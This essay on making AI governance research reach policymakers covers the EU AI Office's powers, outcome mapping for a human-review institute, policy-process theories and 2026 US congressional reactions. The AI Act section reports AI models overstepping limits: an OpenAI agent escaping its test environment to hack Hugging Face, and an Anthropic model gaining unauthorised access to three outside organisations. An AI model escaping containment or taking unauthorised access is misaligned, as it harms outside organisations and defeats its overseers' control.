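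The main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But nobody in 1913 could have written a workable plan for 1946. By then the outcome depended on Soviet espionage, the design of the new United Nations, and individuals such as Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan and, in Dafoe's view, distorted it. It helped to have experts who understood the technology and could get a hearing from the people in power. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years ahead, to fail in the same way, although writing one may still be good preparation.

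Dafoe later left the Centre for the Governance of AI to join Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe said that an adviser inside the company understands the decisions better and can reach more of the people who make them. This fits the model well, but supervisors and consumer groups may give less weight to advice from a company's employee. In Cash and colleagues' terms, Dafoe's advice probably became more salient and, to some outsiders, less legitimate.

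For the human review team, the asset-decision model is probably less useful than a date in the supervisor's calendar. The model is better suited to the kind of decision Dafoe applied it to, which may be ten years away and made by someone not yet elected. Dafoe argues that structural risks are often like this, because it is harder to identify a single agent whose behaviour would avert the harm.

### When the addressee's power is in dispute

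An office can have a legal power and still face a dispute over whether that power covers a particular case. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that the Commission can now demand to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. These powers apply wherever the company is based, and a company that refuses a request for information can be fined for the refusal alone.

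The rules had taken effect a year earlier, in August 2025, and required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models posed. During that first year, the AI Office discussed compliance with providers but couldn't enforce the rules, according to the European Commission's guidance. The Commission used its new powers quickly. In late August, it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

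Two incidents that summer then raised the question of how far the powers reach. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

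Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply because it exempts research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks out of a closed test and into another company's computers doesn't clearly fit either description. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the Commission's thinking, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still studying the companies' replies, and a formal investigation could begin that month or in January.

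The argument about the exemption predates the incidents. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned that the exceptions for research often do not fit how AI researchers work, so the Act can apply to people who assume they are exempt. This gives the Commission's side some support, but the paper treated the Act's reach as a problem for researchers to solve and did not consider a case like this one.

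These incidents were accidents more than structural harms, but they show why reading the relevant article of a law may not settle whether an actor has the power to act. In September 2026, a researcher with a finding on how AI companies isolate their test systems could reasonably have addressed it to the AI Office. By December, it was unclear whether the office could act on it.

That researcher would have had other options. The companies can improve their test systems without anyone's permission. Legislators could narrow the exemption, though that would take longer. The dispute also created a new use for legal research, because a good analysis of Article 2 would have had a known reader and a deadline of a few weeks.

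An office also needs enough people to use its powers. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A short-staffed office may have no time to read a long paper but may welcome a test procedure it can use unchanged.

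### Research that has no addressee yet

Carol Weiss, who helped to introduce theories of change to evaluation, had earlier studied how officials use research, and the results are a problem for the addressee test. In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Weiss drew on interviews with senior people in American mental health agencies, who could seldom point to a study that had settled a particular decision. More often, ideas from research had gradually changed which problems they noticed and which solutions seemed reasonable. Many of them didn't think of themselves as making decisions. Policy built up from memos, meetings and small budget choices until few options remained. These officials might not have been able to say which decision a finding would change, or by when.

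*Gradual Disempowerment* gave people a name for a problem, and other researchers have since criticised it, extended it and proposed remedies. An editor who insisted on knowing who would act on its findings would have turned it down, because it doesn't identify an office to act or a deadline for acting.

But Weiss also warned, in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), that when research reaches officials indirectly, weak and oversimplified findings get through along with the good ones. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on public debt spread in much this way, along with its errors. Authors may also use the idea of indirect influence as an excuse, since anyone whose paper has had no effect can claim that it is slowly changing minds.

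So the objection is strongest when an idea is new and nobody has a relevant decision to make, and weak when someone is already scheduled to make one. A team that knows the financial supervisor is drafting guidance on loans should send its evidence to the supervisor rather than only to a journal. A team that aims to change how people think can still say whose thinking it wants to change, and what those people might write or say differently in a few years.

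Another objection is that some conceptual questions have to come before any recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues write that there is no compelling positive vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep real influence. They also ask how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces them. The statistics office in the table would need an answer to that second question. If a loan officer uses AI to read files twice as fast and nearly always accepts its advice, the office has to decide whether to count the decision as the officer's or the AI's. Until someone has a good answer, the office could publish a precise figure that means very little.

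It also matters which mechanism is at work. A rule that binds every lender addresses only competition between firms, which is one of the ways Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence. Someone who thought competition was the whole problem might mistake such a rule for a complete solution.

This objection holds when different answers to the conceptual question would lead the addressee to act differently. They probably would for the tax and the statistics, but they wouldn't for some other measures. On almost any view of what a good future with AI looks like, a person who loses a loan because the bank confused them with someone of the same name ought to be able to get the mistake corrected. The team can work on that appeal now, while other people work on the vision.

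Rudolf Laine, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, has defended work for which it is hard to draw a causal chain. Laine was commenting on Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a post that doubted many of the usual remedies and proposed others. Laine distinguishes between blocking a clear sequence of steps to catastrophe and maintaining "the basic premises that make things not broken". Laine argues that for about 200 years, what was good for the powerful has been remarkably closely linked to what was good for ordinary people. It seems wise to keep that link, even if nobody can say exactly which disaster would follow without it.

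Laine's example is the decision to resist communism in the 1950s. "Freedom is good" was a vague reason, and people hadn't yet agreed that market economies would make them richer in the long run. Laine thinks resisting it was still the right bet for anyone who cared about human welfare.

The example supports Laine up to a point. People often have to protect courts, elections or a free press before they know what the next threat will be, and if they had to lay out a full chain of steps first, they would act too late. But the same vague reason helped to justify the American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. People who accepted it knew which side to be on but had little help in choosing what to do.

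Laine's argument is therefore a good basis for deciding what to protect and for funding that work over many years. It is a weaker reason for not saying who should act, because specific people have to do the protecting. A group that wants to keep courts independent of the companies that supply their AI can accept all of Laine's reasoning and still need to know which official signs the software contract and when the current contract expires.

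## Choosing whom to work with directly: outcome mapping

Researchers will often never meet the official who would have to act on their findings. Outcome mapping is a method for planning work with the people a small organisation can get to know, through whom it hopes to affect others beyond its reach. Suppose the human review team is a research institute with five staff. It can't talk to every employer and lender that has stopped checking its AI's decisions, and it has little chance of meeting the minister who could make them start again. But it can get to know a standards committee, the policy team at the financial supervisor, and an association of auditors who check firms' AI systems.

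Earl, Carden and Smutylo set out the method in *Outcome Mapping* (2001), a manual for the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public corporation that supports research in developing countries. They give the example of a rural development charity that can't influence the minister of finance but can influence farmers' organisations, which can then lobby the ministry. The charity should therefore list the farmers' organisations, but not the minister, among its partners.

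### Why the method stops short of impact

Donors increasingly wanted IDRC and similar bodies to show that their projects had improved many people's lives. Earl and colleagues thought this was unreliable at best for research, because results reach people by "long, busy, discontinuous pathways" and many other organisations contribute along the way. They also saw a paradox in the demand. An outside agency has most control at the start of a project, when it sets the budget and chooses the location. If the project goes well, local people take over and the agency's influence declines, so donors ask it to claim credit when it has the least influence. An agency focused on claiming credit also has little reason to find out what others contributed.

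Their solution was to narrow the meaning of "outcome" to a change in the behaviour, relationships or activities of the people the programme deals with directly. If a programme installs water filters, for example, evaluators would usually count the filters and measure the contaminants. Earl and colleagues would also ask whether the people in charge of the water test it, change the filters and call in an expert when necessary, because otherwise the water won't stay clean. The programme then claims only to have contributed to the change. (Showing that it caused the change takes other methods.)

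Practitioners often draw this as three circles, one inside another. CISU's *Outcome Mapping*, a guide from a Danish association of civil society groups, calls them the spheres of control, influence and interest. The sphere of control contains the programme's own activities and outputs. The sphere of influence contains the people the programme works with, and their changes in behaviour are the outcomes. The outer circle, the sphere of interest, contains the impact; BetterEvaluation's *Outcome Mapping* calls it the sphere of concern. The institute controls its experiments and papers, and it can influence the committee, the supervisor's team and the auditors. Whether a rejected applicant gets a mistake corrected is in its sphere of interest.

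### The seven design steps

Outcome mapping has twelve steps. The first seven are for design, and the rest are for monitoring and evaluation. Smutylo warns in *Outcome mapping* (2005) that the method doesn't help a team set its priorities, so the institute must already have decided to work on human review.

**Vision.** The team describes the world it hopes for, which should be well beyond what it could achieve alone. For the institute, this might be a country in which anyone an AI turns down for a job or loan can ask a person to review the decision, and firms correct their mistakes. An evaluator would ask what the institute contributed to this vision, and wouldn't fault it if the vision hadn't come true.

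The **mission** is how the programme will support the vision. The institute will find out what makes human review work and help the people who write, enforce and check the rules to use its findings.

**Boundary partners.** Earl and colleagues chose this name because the programme is at the boundary of its partners' world and doesn't control them. They advise having no more than four or five types of partner. Organisations whose help the programme needs, but whose behaviour it isn't trying to change, are strategic partners. The institute's strategic partners would include the foundation that funds it and a consumer group that passes on complaints from borrowers. Its boundary partners might look like this:

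| Boundary partner | What the institute can offer | Whom the partner can affect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committee | Evidence on how long a proper review takes | Every firm that follows the standard | Firms can afford to send more people to meetings |
| Supervisor's policy team | Draft wording and a test it can use unchanged | Every lender it supervises | Its managers may have other priorities |
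| Association of auditors | A way to tell real review from token review | The employers and lenders that its members audit | Those firms pay the auditors |

None of these partners decides on job or loan applications, but each can affect many firms that do, so working with them is a good use of five people's time. The auditors weren't in the seven-link chain. They could do some of the checking that a short-staffed authority can't, and they are the only one of the three partners that visits employers.

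**Outcome challenges.** For each partner, the team describes how that partner would behave if the programme were extremely successful. Earl and colleagues recommend writing this in the present tense and usually without percentages or deadlines, so that staff don't concentrate on whatever is easiest to count. For the auditors, it could read:

> The institute intends to see an auditors' association that teaches its members to recognise token review, tests for it whenever it audits a hiring or lending system, publishes a yearly summary of its findings, and supports members who report a failure against a client's wishes.

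**Progress markers.** These are the observable steps toward the outcome challenge, in three grades. The team would *expect to see* some changes early on, mostly as a reaction to its own activities. It would *like to see* more active engagement, and it would *love to see* a profound change. A full set has up to fifteen markers. Here is one of each grade for the auditors:

- **Expect to see:** the association sends members to the institute's workshop and comments on its draft test.
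- **Like to see:** members use the test in their own audits, by planting errors in sample files and checking how long reviewers spend on each one.
- **Love to see:** the association makes the test compulsory in audits of hiring and lending systems, and disciplines members who skip it to please a client.

According to Earl and colleagues, a team has set its markers too low if partners often reach the top grade early in a programme. They also want partners to agree to the markers. The association would probably accept the first two markers and object to the third, which could cost its members business. It is better for the institute to hear that objection at the start than in the third year.

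Earl and colleagues allow dates on some markers but don't want deadlines to become the main purpose. The institute should probably care more about dates than they did, because EU rules on human oversight of hiring and credit decisions start to apply in December 2027. Auditors who adopt the test in 2029 will have missed the period when firms set up their review teams.

**Strategy maps.** For each outcome challenge, the team sorts what it plans to do into six cells. The rows separate work aimed at the partner from work aimed at the partner's surroundings. The columns separate causal strategies, which produce a direct effect, from persuasive ones and from supportive ones, which build lasting relationships. For the auditors, the map might be:

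| | Causal | Persuasive | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at the association** | Write the test and hand it over | Run a workshop on token review | Have one researcher advise the association for two years |
| **Aimed at its surroundings** | Empty | Publish examples of token review in the trade press | Hold regular meetings of auditors, the committee and the supervisor |

Earl and colleagues accept that some cells may stay empty, but the empty cell here is the one for incentives and rules, which are the source of a structural risk. The institute can't make firms commission audits or punish them for failing one. The supervisor might be able to, so the institute's work with the auditors depends heavily on its work with the supervisor's team.

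**Organisational practices.** Finally, the team decides how it will stay effective. Earl and colleagues list eight practices: looking for new ideas and opportunities, seeking feedback from well-informed outsiders, winning support from superiors, redesigning products and services, checking on people the programme has already helped, sharing what it has learned, experimenting, and reflecting on its work. The institute might phone auditors a year after the workshop to ask whether firms have learned to game the test, and ask a retired bank manager for a blunt opinion of its work.

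Earl and colleagues designed this process as a three-day workshop for 18 to 25 people and note that small projects rarely need so much detail. INTRAC's *Outcome Mapping* (2024) points out that many organisations use only parts of the method. An institute with five staff could get much of the value by choosing its partners, writing their progress markers, and reviewing both every few months.

### A dairy project in Kenya

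Researchers have used outcome mapping both to plan their influence on policy and to study it afterwards. The Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank, developed a version for policy work called the RAPID Outcome Mapping Approach. According to Mendizabal's *The Alignment, Interest and Influence Matrix (AIIM)*, the approach's users included ODI and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID).

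ODI also used outcome mapping to study the Smallholder Dairy Project, which ran in Kenya from 1997 to 2005 with British funding. *Informal Traders Lock Horns with the Formal Milk Industry* (Leksmono, Young and colleagues, 2006) reports that informal traders handled more than 80 percent of the milk that reached the market, although selling raw milk in towns was illegal and Kenya Dairy Board inspectors harassed the sellers. The project began with farming techniques but turned to policy after reviewers concluded in 2000 that farmers would struggle to adopt the techniques under existing policies. It had useful evidence, including the finding that nearly all consumers boiled their milk, which minimised the health risk.

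The researchers couldn't campaign openly, because two of the three organisations behind the project belonged to the Kenyan state and the third, an international research institute, didn't want to seem involved in local politics. So the researchers worked with advocacy groups such as ActionAid Kenya. When large milk processors launched a "Safe Milk Campaign" against the traders in late 2003, these groups used the project's evidence to respond. Newspapers covered the dispute for months, and the processors withdrew the campaign. In May 2004 the Dairy Board, which had been reluctant, helped host a forum where the researchers presented their results to ministers and members of parliament.

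By 2006 the board was licensing many small traders and no longer harassed them as it had before. It was also working with a charity to offer them training and business advice. The law hadn't changed, so selling raw milk in towns was still technically illegal. Anyone who looked only for a new law would have recorded a failure and missed the change in how the board treated traders. DFID's *Milking the benefits for small scale dairy vendors in Kenya* later reported that traders had formed a national association and that more than half of the benefits went to producers through higher incomes and to consumers through lower prices.

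The case is better evidence for tracking changes in behaviour than for planning with outcome mapping. The project used logframes for planning, and Leksmono and colleagues applied outcome mapping afterwards, as one of three methods for working out what had changed and why. Much of their evidence came from a workshop with project staff and collaborators, although they checked it in interviews with others. Two of the five authors had worked on the project, one as its manager for over six years. The paper also acknowledges that outside factors helped, especially the change of government after the 2002 election.

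### Partners under competitive pressure

Outcome mapping assumes that partners control the change and want it. Earl and colleagues write that no successful development programme tries to change its partners in ways they don't want. The assumption is reasonable when a village has to maintain its water filters, but a lender that wants to keep its reviewers may be unable to afford them. If the institute had chosen lenders as its boundary partners, it might have built good relationships with many of them but seen little lasting change.

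Outcome mapping partly addresses this problem. The lower row of the strategy map already covers a partner's surroundings. According to the Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *20 years of Outcome Mapping* (2021), practitioners have also added a step before the original seven, in which a team maps everyone in the system, along with their relationships and motives, before choosing partners. This step would help the institute if it used the mapping to ask what each actor would lose by changing.

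For structural AI risk, it makes sense to prefer partners who don't compete in the market concerned, or whose decisions bind all the competitors. The supervisor's team meets both conditions. The standards committee meets them less fully, since some of its members may work for competing firms and firms may be free to ignore its standards. Auditors compete with each other, and a strict auditor can lose clients to a lenient one, so the "love to see" marker is about the association's rules rather than the courage of individual auditors.

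### Good progress and growing harm

Suppose that after two years the association has trained two hundred auditors and adopted the test, so the institute has seen nearly all of its progress markers and its records show a success. But over the same two years, the share of rejected applicants whose case a person looked at has fallen from 30 percent to 10 percent, because most firms never commission an audit.

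Earl and colleagues anticipated a milder version of this complaint, that the method favours easy, short-term achievements. They reply that it does the opposite, because it draws attention to small and often subtle changes without which no large improvement can happen or last. This is a good argument for including such changes in a plan, but it doesn't show that they are enough. They also say that the connection between a programme's results and its intended impact becomes "rational, not empirical", meaning that the team reasons that the results should lead to the impact and doesn't have to measure whether they do.

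This matters more the further the partner is from the harm. Someone who changes a water filter on time will usually get cleaner water. An auditor who learns to recognise token review helps applicants only if firms commission audits, the auditor reports what they find, and somebody acts on the report. The institute would be relying on its reasoning at each of these steps.

In online discussions that ODI summarised in 2007, one participant passed on a colleague's criticism that outcome mapping only moves the problem of proving cause and effect to the point where a programme meets its partners. The colleague added that the method includes no analysis of the forces for and against change, so a team could follow every step and still impose its own plan from above. In reply, the evaluator Rick Davies said that people often cite the difficulty of proving impact because they think an agency's responsibility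 ends with its outputs. He thought they should study the other influences on a result openly and systematically, even if they couldn't measure each one's share.

Earl and colleagues never meant outcome mapping to replace measurement of people's conditions, and INTRAC recommends using other tools alongside it when donors want a full assessment of impact. The institute could measure conditions cheaply by tracking one figure it doesn't control, such as the share of rejected applicants who say a person reconsidered their case. The figure would be a poor measure of the staff's performance, because so much else affects it. But if it worsened for two years while the progress markers improved, the institute would have a strong reason to reconsider its choice of partners.

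### When the strongest actors are rivals

Some of the organisations with the most influence over human review may want less of it. A company that sells fully automated hiring software, for example, makes money from the change the institute is trying to reverse. INTRAC also warns that outcome mapping may be less useful for tracking change in people outside a programme, such as the targets of policy campaigns, because it relies on partners who take part and assess themselves.

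The Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *Outcome Mapping Practitioner Guide* suggests thinking of hostile or unreachable people as "future boundary partners who don't know it yet". This is sensible advice about people who are merely badly informed or hard to meet, but it is less convincing about the software company, which may understand the institute's aims and oppose them for that reason.

ODI's alignment, interest and influence matrix is more useful here. *Alignment, Interest, Influence Matrix* (Hearn, 2014) recommends it for thinking about opponents as well as partners. Alignment means agreement with the team's aims, and interest means commitment to the issue, whichever side the actor is on. A 2026 worksheet from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, still uses the matrix and has users ask whether each actor spends time and money on the issue, attends events about it and speaks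 about it in public. Typical boundary partners are high in both alignment and interest, while the software company would be high in interest but low in alignment. For such actors, i2Insights' *Analysing key policy actors with the alignment, interest and influence matrix (AIIM)* recommends trying to change their minds or neutralise their influence, perhaps by changing the terms of the debate.

Participants in ODI's discussions also suggested ways to deal with powerful people. A programme in eastern Indonesia recruited a few respected senior figures who could influence its other partners. Enrique Mendizabal, then at ODI, recommended pilot projects, because opponents find it harder to dispute something people have done than an opinion. The institute could persuade one lender to bring back its reviewers for six months and publish the mistakes they caught. That might convince other lenders that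 human review works, but not that they could afford it while their rivals went without.

The Kenyan milk processors changed their behaviour even though they were nobody's partners. Leksmono and colleagues think the processors withdrew their campaign against the traders mainly because they feared the bad publicity would backfire on them. Afterwards they advertised the benefits of processed milk instead, and some encouraged traders to sell their products. So a team can sometimes change a rival's behaviour through public pressure, though it may need allies who are freer to campaign than researchers are.

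The institute would find this harder. Most people who spoke up in the Kenyan dispute supported the traders, whose milk many of them bought. Rejected applicants often don't know whether anyone read their application, so they can't complain that nobody did. The consumer group's complaints are some of the best evidence the institute has of what happens to these applicants, and the group can campaign in ways the institute can't. The group probably deserves as much of the institute's time as the auditors do, even though the institute isn't trying to change the group's behaviour.

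## Finding out when a policymaker can act

Even a well-chosen partner may accept a finding but be unable to act on it. In mid-September 2026, when much of Washington was alarmed about AI, US Senator John Kennedy had a bill requiring AI companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy hoped to pass it by asking whether any senator objected. He said that passing an AI bill by the ordinary route "would be impossible" before the November elections, and probably for some weeks after them.

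A senator can propose a law, but most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, floor time in both chambers and usually a willing president. Political scientists have three well-known theories of when policymakers can overcome such obstacles. All three grew out of research on American politics in the 1980s and 1990s, but a researcher would watch for different things under each.

### Kingdon: a short window and a ready proposal

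John Kingdon wanted to know why officials suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews over four years with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently.

In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, because a statistic gets worse, a disaster happens or an existing programme visibly fails. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups work on proposals. Most proposals disappear, and those that last tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests.

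A big change becomes likely when somebody brings all three together during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal, and others open after a crash or a scandal. They close when attention moves on, when officials feel they have done something, or when nobody has a usable proposal. It takes years to draft an idea, cost it and get specialists used to it, so anyone who starts when the window opens is usually too late. Kingdon found that successful advocates had their proposal ready and looked for a problem to attach it to. Supporters of urban mass transit presented it first as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to the energy shortages of the 1970s.

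A slow harm is less likely to prompt policymakers to act because no single event makes it news. In the human review case, lenders dismiss their reviewers one at a time, and no single dismissal makes headlines. The opportunity to act will probably come from something else, such as a scandal at one lender, a change of government or a scheduled review of the law. The team should therefore publish the share of rejected applicants whose case a person looked at, every year and by the same method, so that a decline is visible. It should also keep a short draft rule up to date, with an estimate of what the rule would cost lenders. Finally, it needs to decide in advance which opportunities not to pursue. For example, a scandal about biased hiring software might lead to a rule on bias testing that doesn't cover human reviewers.

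An account of why AI safety research reached governments gives this advice some support. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) reports on a British workshop of 13 people: five university researchers, four staff of regulatory bodies, and four people from think tanks, civil society and business. The participants discussed AI systems that form long relationships with users, and asked what behavioural scientists could learn from the AI safety community, whose successes included national AI safety institutes and regular international summits.

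Pi and colleagues attribute these successes to three habits. AI safety researchers supplied numbers, such as scores on tests of model capabilities. They recommended specific steps, such as requiring red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. And they proposed additions to existing rules, such as wider testing standards, instead of a new legal regime. Participants also advised researchers to build relationships with officials before a problem does serious harm.

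All of this would help a proposal survive in Kingdon's policy stream. But the workshop didn't compare AI safety with a field that had the same habits and failed, and most participants worked on AI safety or on critical theory about AI. Pi and colleagues also concede that public fascination with human extinction may have helped. Researchers on structural risk can copy the habits but may not attract the same fascination. They also have fewer numbers to offer, since it is easier to score a model on a test than to measure how much influence a country's people have lost.

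Opponents can prepare as well. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (2025), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh apply Kingdon's framework to generative AI and treat the launch of ChatGPT as the event that drew attention to it. They argue that the largest technology companies now influence every stream, mainly for their own benefit. Their article interprets a single case, but the warning seems reasonable. When a window opens on hiring software, the companies that sell it will probably have their own draft rule and more people to promote it.

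### Sabatier: coalitions that last a decade

Paul Sabatier expected new policies to meet much more resistance than Kingdon's theory might suggest, so that a good draft and some luck would not be enough. He introduced the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. He argued that in any field of policy, legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share basic beliefs form coalitions that compete with each other for a decade or more. He chose that time span partly because Carol Weiss had found that research changes officials' thinking gradually.

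The framework divides beliefs into three layers. The deep core contains basic values, such as how much weight to give liberty or equality, and Sabatier compared changing it to a religious conversion. The policy core applies those values to one field. For lending, it might include a belief about whether the market or the state should decide how banks judge applicants. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how many minutes a reviewer needs per file. Evidence fairly often changes secondary beliefs but seldom changes core beliefs, because people doubt findings that threaten them. Opponents also tend to overestimate each other's power and malice, which Sabatier and colleagues called the devil shift.

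On this account, major change usually needs a shock from outside the field, such as an election or a recession, that gives one coalition an advantage. Later versions added other routes, including a negotiated agreement once both sides find the stalemate intolerable. A slow harm doesn't produce such a shock, and the evidence for it is usually ambiguous enough that each side can interpret it differently. If the team shows that reviewers are disappearing, a consumer group will see applicants losing their rights while a lenders' association will see an industry becoming more efficient, and more data on the disappearance won't settle their disagreement.

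It therefore makes sense to identify the coalitions first, then look for a question on which evidence could move both. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn from each other mostly when the conflict was moderate, the question was measurable and they met in a respected professional forum. How long a reviewer needs to spot a planted error is one such question. Before collecting any data, the team could ask the lenders' economists and the consumer group to agree on what result would change their minds. It should also tell its funder that changing the law may take ten years, so the work should not be judged by whether a law has passed after two.

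Sorting people into coalitions by their employer can be misleading. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent personalised questionnaires to 12 decision makers in government, business, universities and civil society in North America and Europe. They asked about 13 "levers of power", from regulators and professional events to norms and personal contacts. An executive at a large technology company reported making some choices for the good of society, while an academic weighed projects by their cost-effectiveness. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that advocates may do best to recruit people one by one, with reasons that suit each person.

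One respondent, a senator, said he relies on interest groups because he has too many issues to study alone. He asks each group who disagrees with it and why, and if he later finds a major objection that the group left out, he immediately discounts its view. A team that visits such a senator should open with the lenders' best argument, which is probably that tired reviewers make some decisions worse.

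The sample is tiny, and Mackenzie and colleagues don't claim that their findings generalise. They also noticed that although almost everyone who answered the question said stakeholders could contact them, most were in practice out of reach for the general public. One public servant said stakeholders could get in touch, but declined to answer most questions for safety and security reasons.

### Baumgartner and Jones: long stability, then a new venue

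Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy in a field can stay almost the same for decades and then change within a few years. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they start from the fact that a legislature can attend to only a few issues at once and leaves the rest to small groups of specialists. As long as those specialists keep control and their work is viewed favourably, outsiders have little reason to interfere.

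Policy changes when critics spread a different view of an issue and take the issue to a new venue, such as a court, a state government or another committee, where people aren't committed to the old policy. Each new participant attracts others, so change speeds up.

Their best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, one federal commission and one congressional committee controlled it, and the press was enthusiastic. Critics then raised safety and environmental concerns in licensing hearings, courts and state governments. More congressional committees became involved, and press coverage turned hostile. Most of this happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, by which time power companies had almost stopped ordering reactors.

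Jones and Baumgartner later looked for the same pattern in decades of US government budgets. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to a steady flow of news from many independent sources, the yearly percentage changes would roughly form a bell curve. The actual changes include far more tiny ones and far more huge ones than a bell curve would. Statisticians call such a distribution leptokurtic, meaning it has a tall peak and fat tails.

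For a slow harm, this suggests that governments will do too little for a long time and may then do too much in a hurry. The nuclear case is somewhat encouraging because the policy had largely changed before the famous accident. The team should therefore list the venues that could take up human review and ask which are least influenced by the usual view that automation saves everyone money. A parliamentary finance committee may favour that view. An employment court has to decide whether an employer treated an applicant lawfully, so the savings hardly matter to its decision. A data protection authority or an ombudsman might also take up the issue.

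The team should also prepare for a hasty reaction. After a scandal, legislators who had ignored human review for years might require a person to approve every application, even those the AI accepted. A draft that limits review to contested rejections would be useful then.

Mackenzie and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Most of their respondents felt able to make major changes in their organisations, notably during external upheavals. A senior rabbi described moving services online and adapting funerals in the pandemic as "reimagining centuries of tradition within a matter of days". The paper also calls such moments punctuated equilibria, but it takes the term from the economist Masahiko Aoki, who used it for institutions in general. The rabbi's story therefore illustrates how a crisis can loosen habits, but it is little evidence about venues.

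### What followed Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit the AI company Anthropic after four months, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any shares, and his post had more than 115 million views by 9 September.

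Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post with those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about a million in two days. Coxon's argument hardly differed from theirs, but it came after the hacks by both companies' models had come to light and after people across the US had protested against data centres in July (Center for AI Safety, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, likened the situation to a powder keg that Coxon stumbled into.

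*Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an automated entry on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, classed the resignation as a hazard because it recorded no harm from it. The resignation is therefore a useful test case for slow harms, since a warning rather than a disaster gave policymakers a chance to act, although the July hacks had already made such a chance more likely.

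*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. They could draw on dozens of AI bills that members had already introduced (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The table lists the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who promoted it | Ready before 8 September? | What followed |
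|---|---|---|---|
| Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Yes | They pressed congressional leaders for a vote |
| Kill switch that a person can activate | Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Yes | Lieu promoted it again; Kennedy brought a separate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, a broad law on advanced AI | Representatives Trahan (Democrat) and Obernolte (Republican) | Yes | Trahan issued a revised version without Obernolte's formal support |
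| Permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal AI department | Senator Sanders (independent) and Representative Casar (Democrat) | No bill yet | They unveiled it on 23 September |
| Voluntary accord on AI safety | The White House and six companies | Unclear | They signed it on 29 September and set deadlines on 3 December |

Members first turned to bills they already had, as Kingdon would expect. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the warnings had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals". The Sanders and Casar bill, which would also create the new department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), came out two weeks later, when the House was due to be in recess.

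The problem and policy streams were ready, but the politics stream wasn't. On 11 September, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the elections. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation, and on 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By late September, the only measure with a plausible chance before the elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

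Sabatier's framework fits the reactions in Congress fairly well. The senior Democrat on one House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Moran, who had co-sponsored a kill switch, still wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The 115 million views seem to have energised existing supporters of regulation more than they won new ones.

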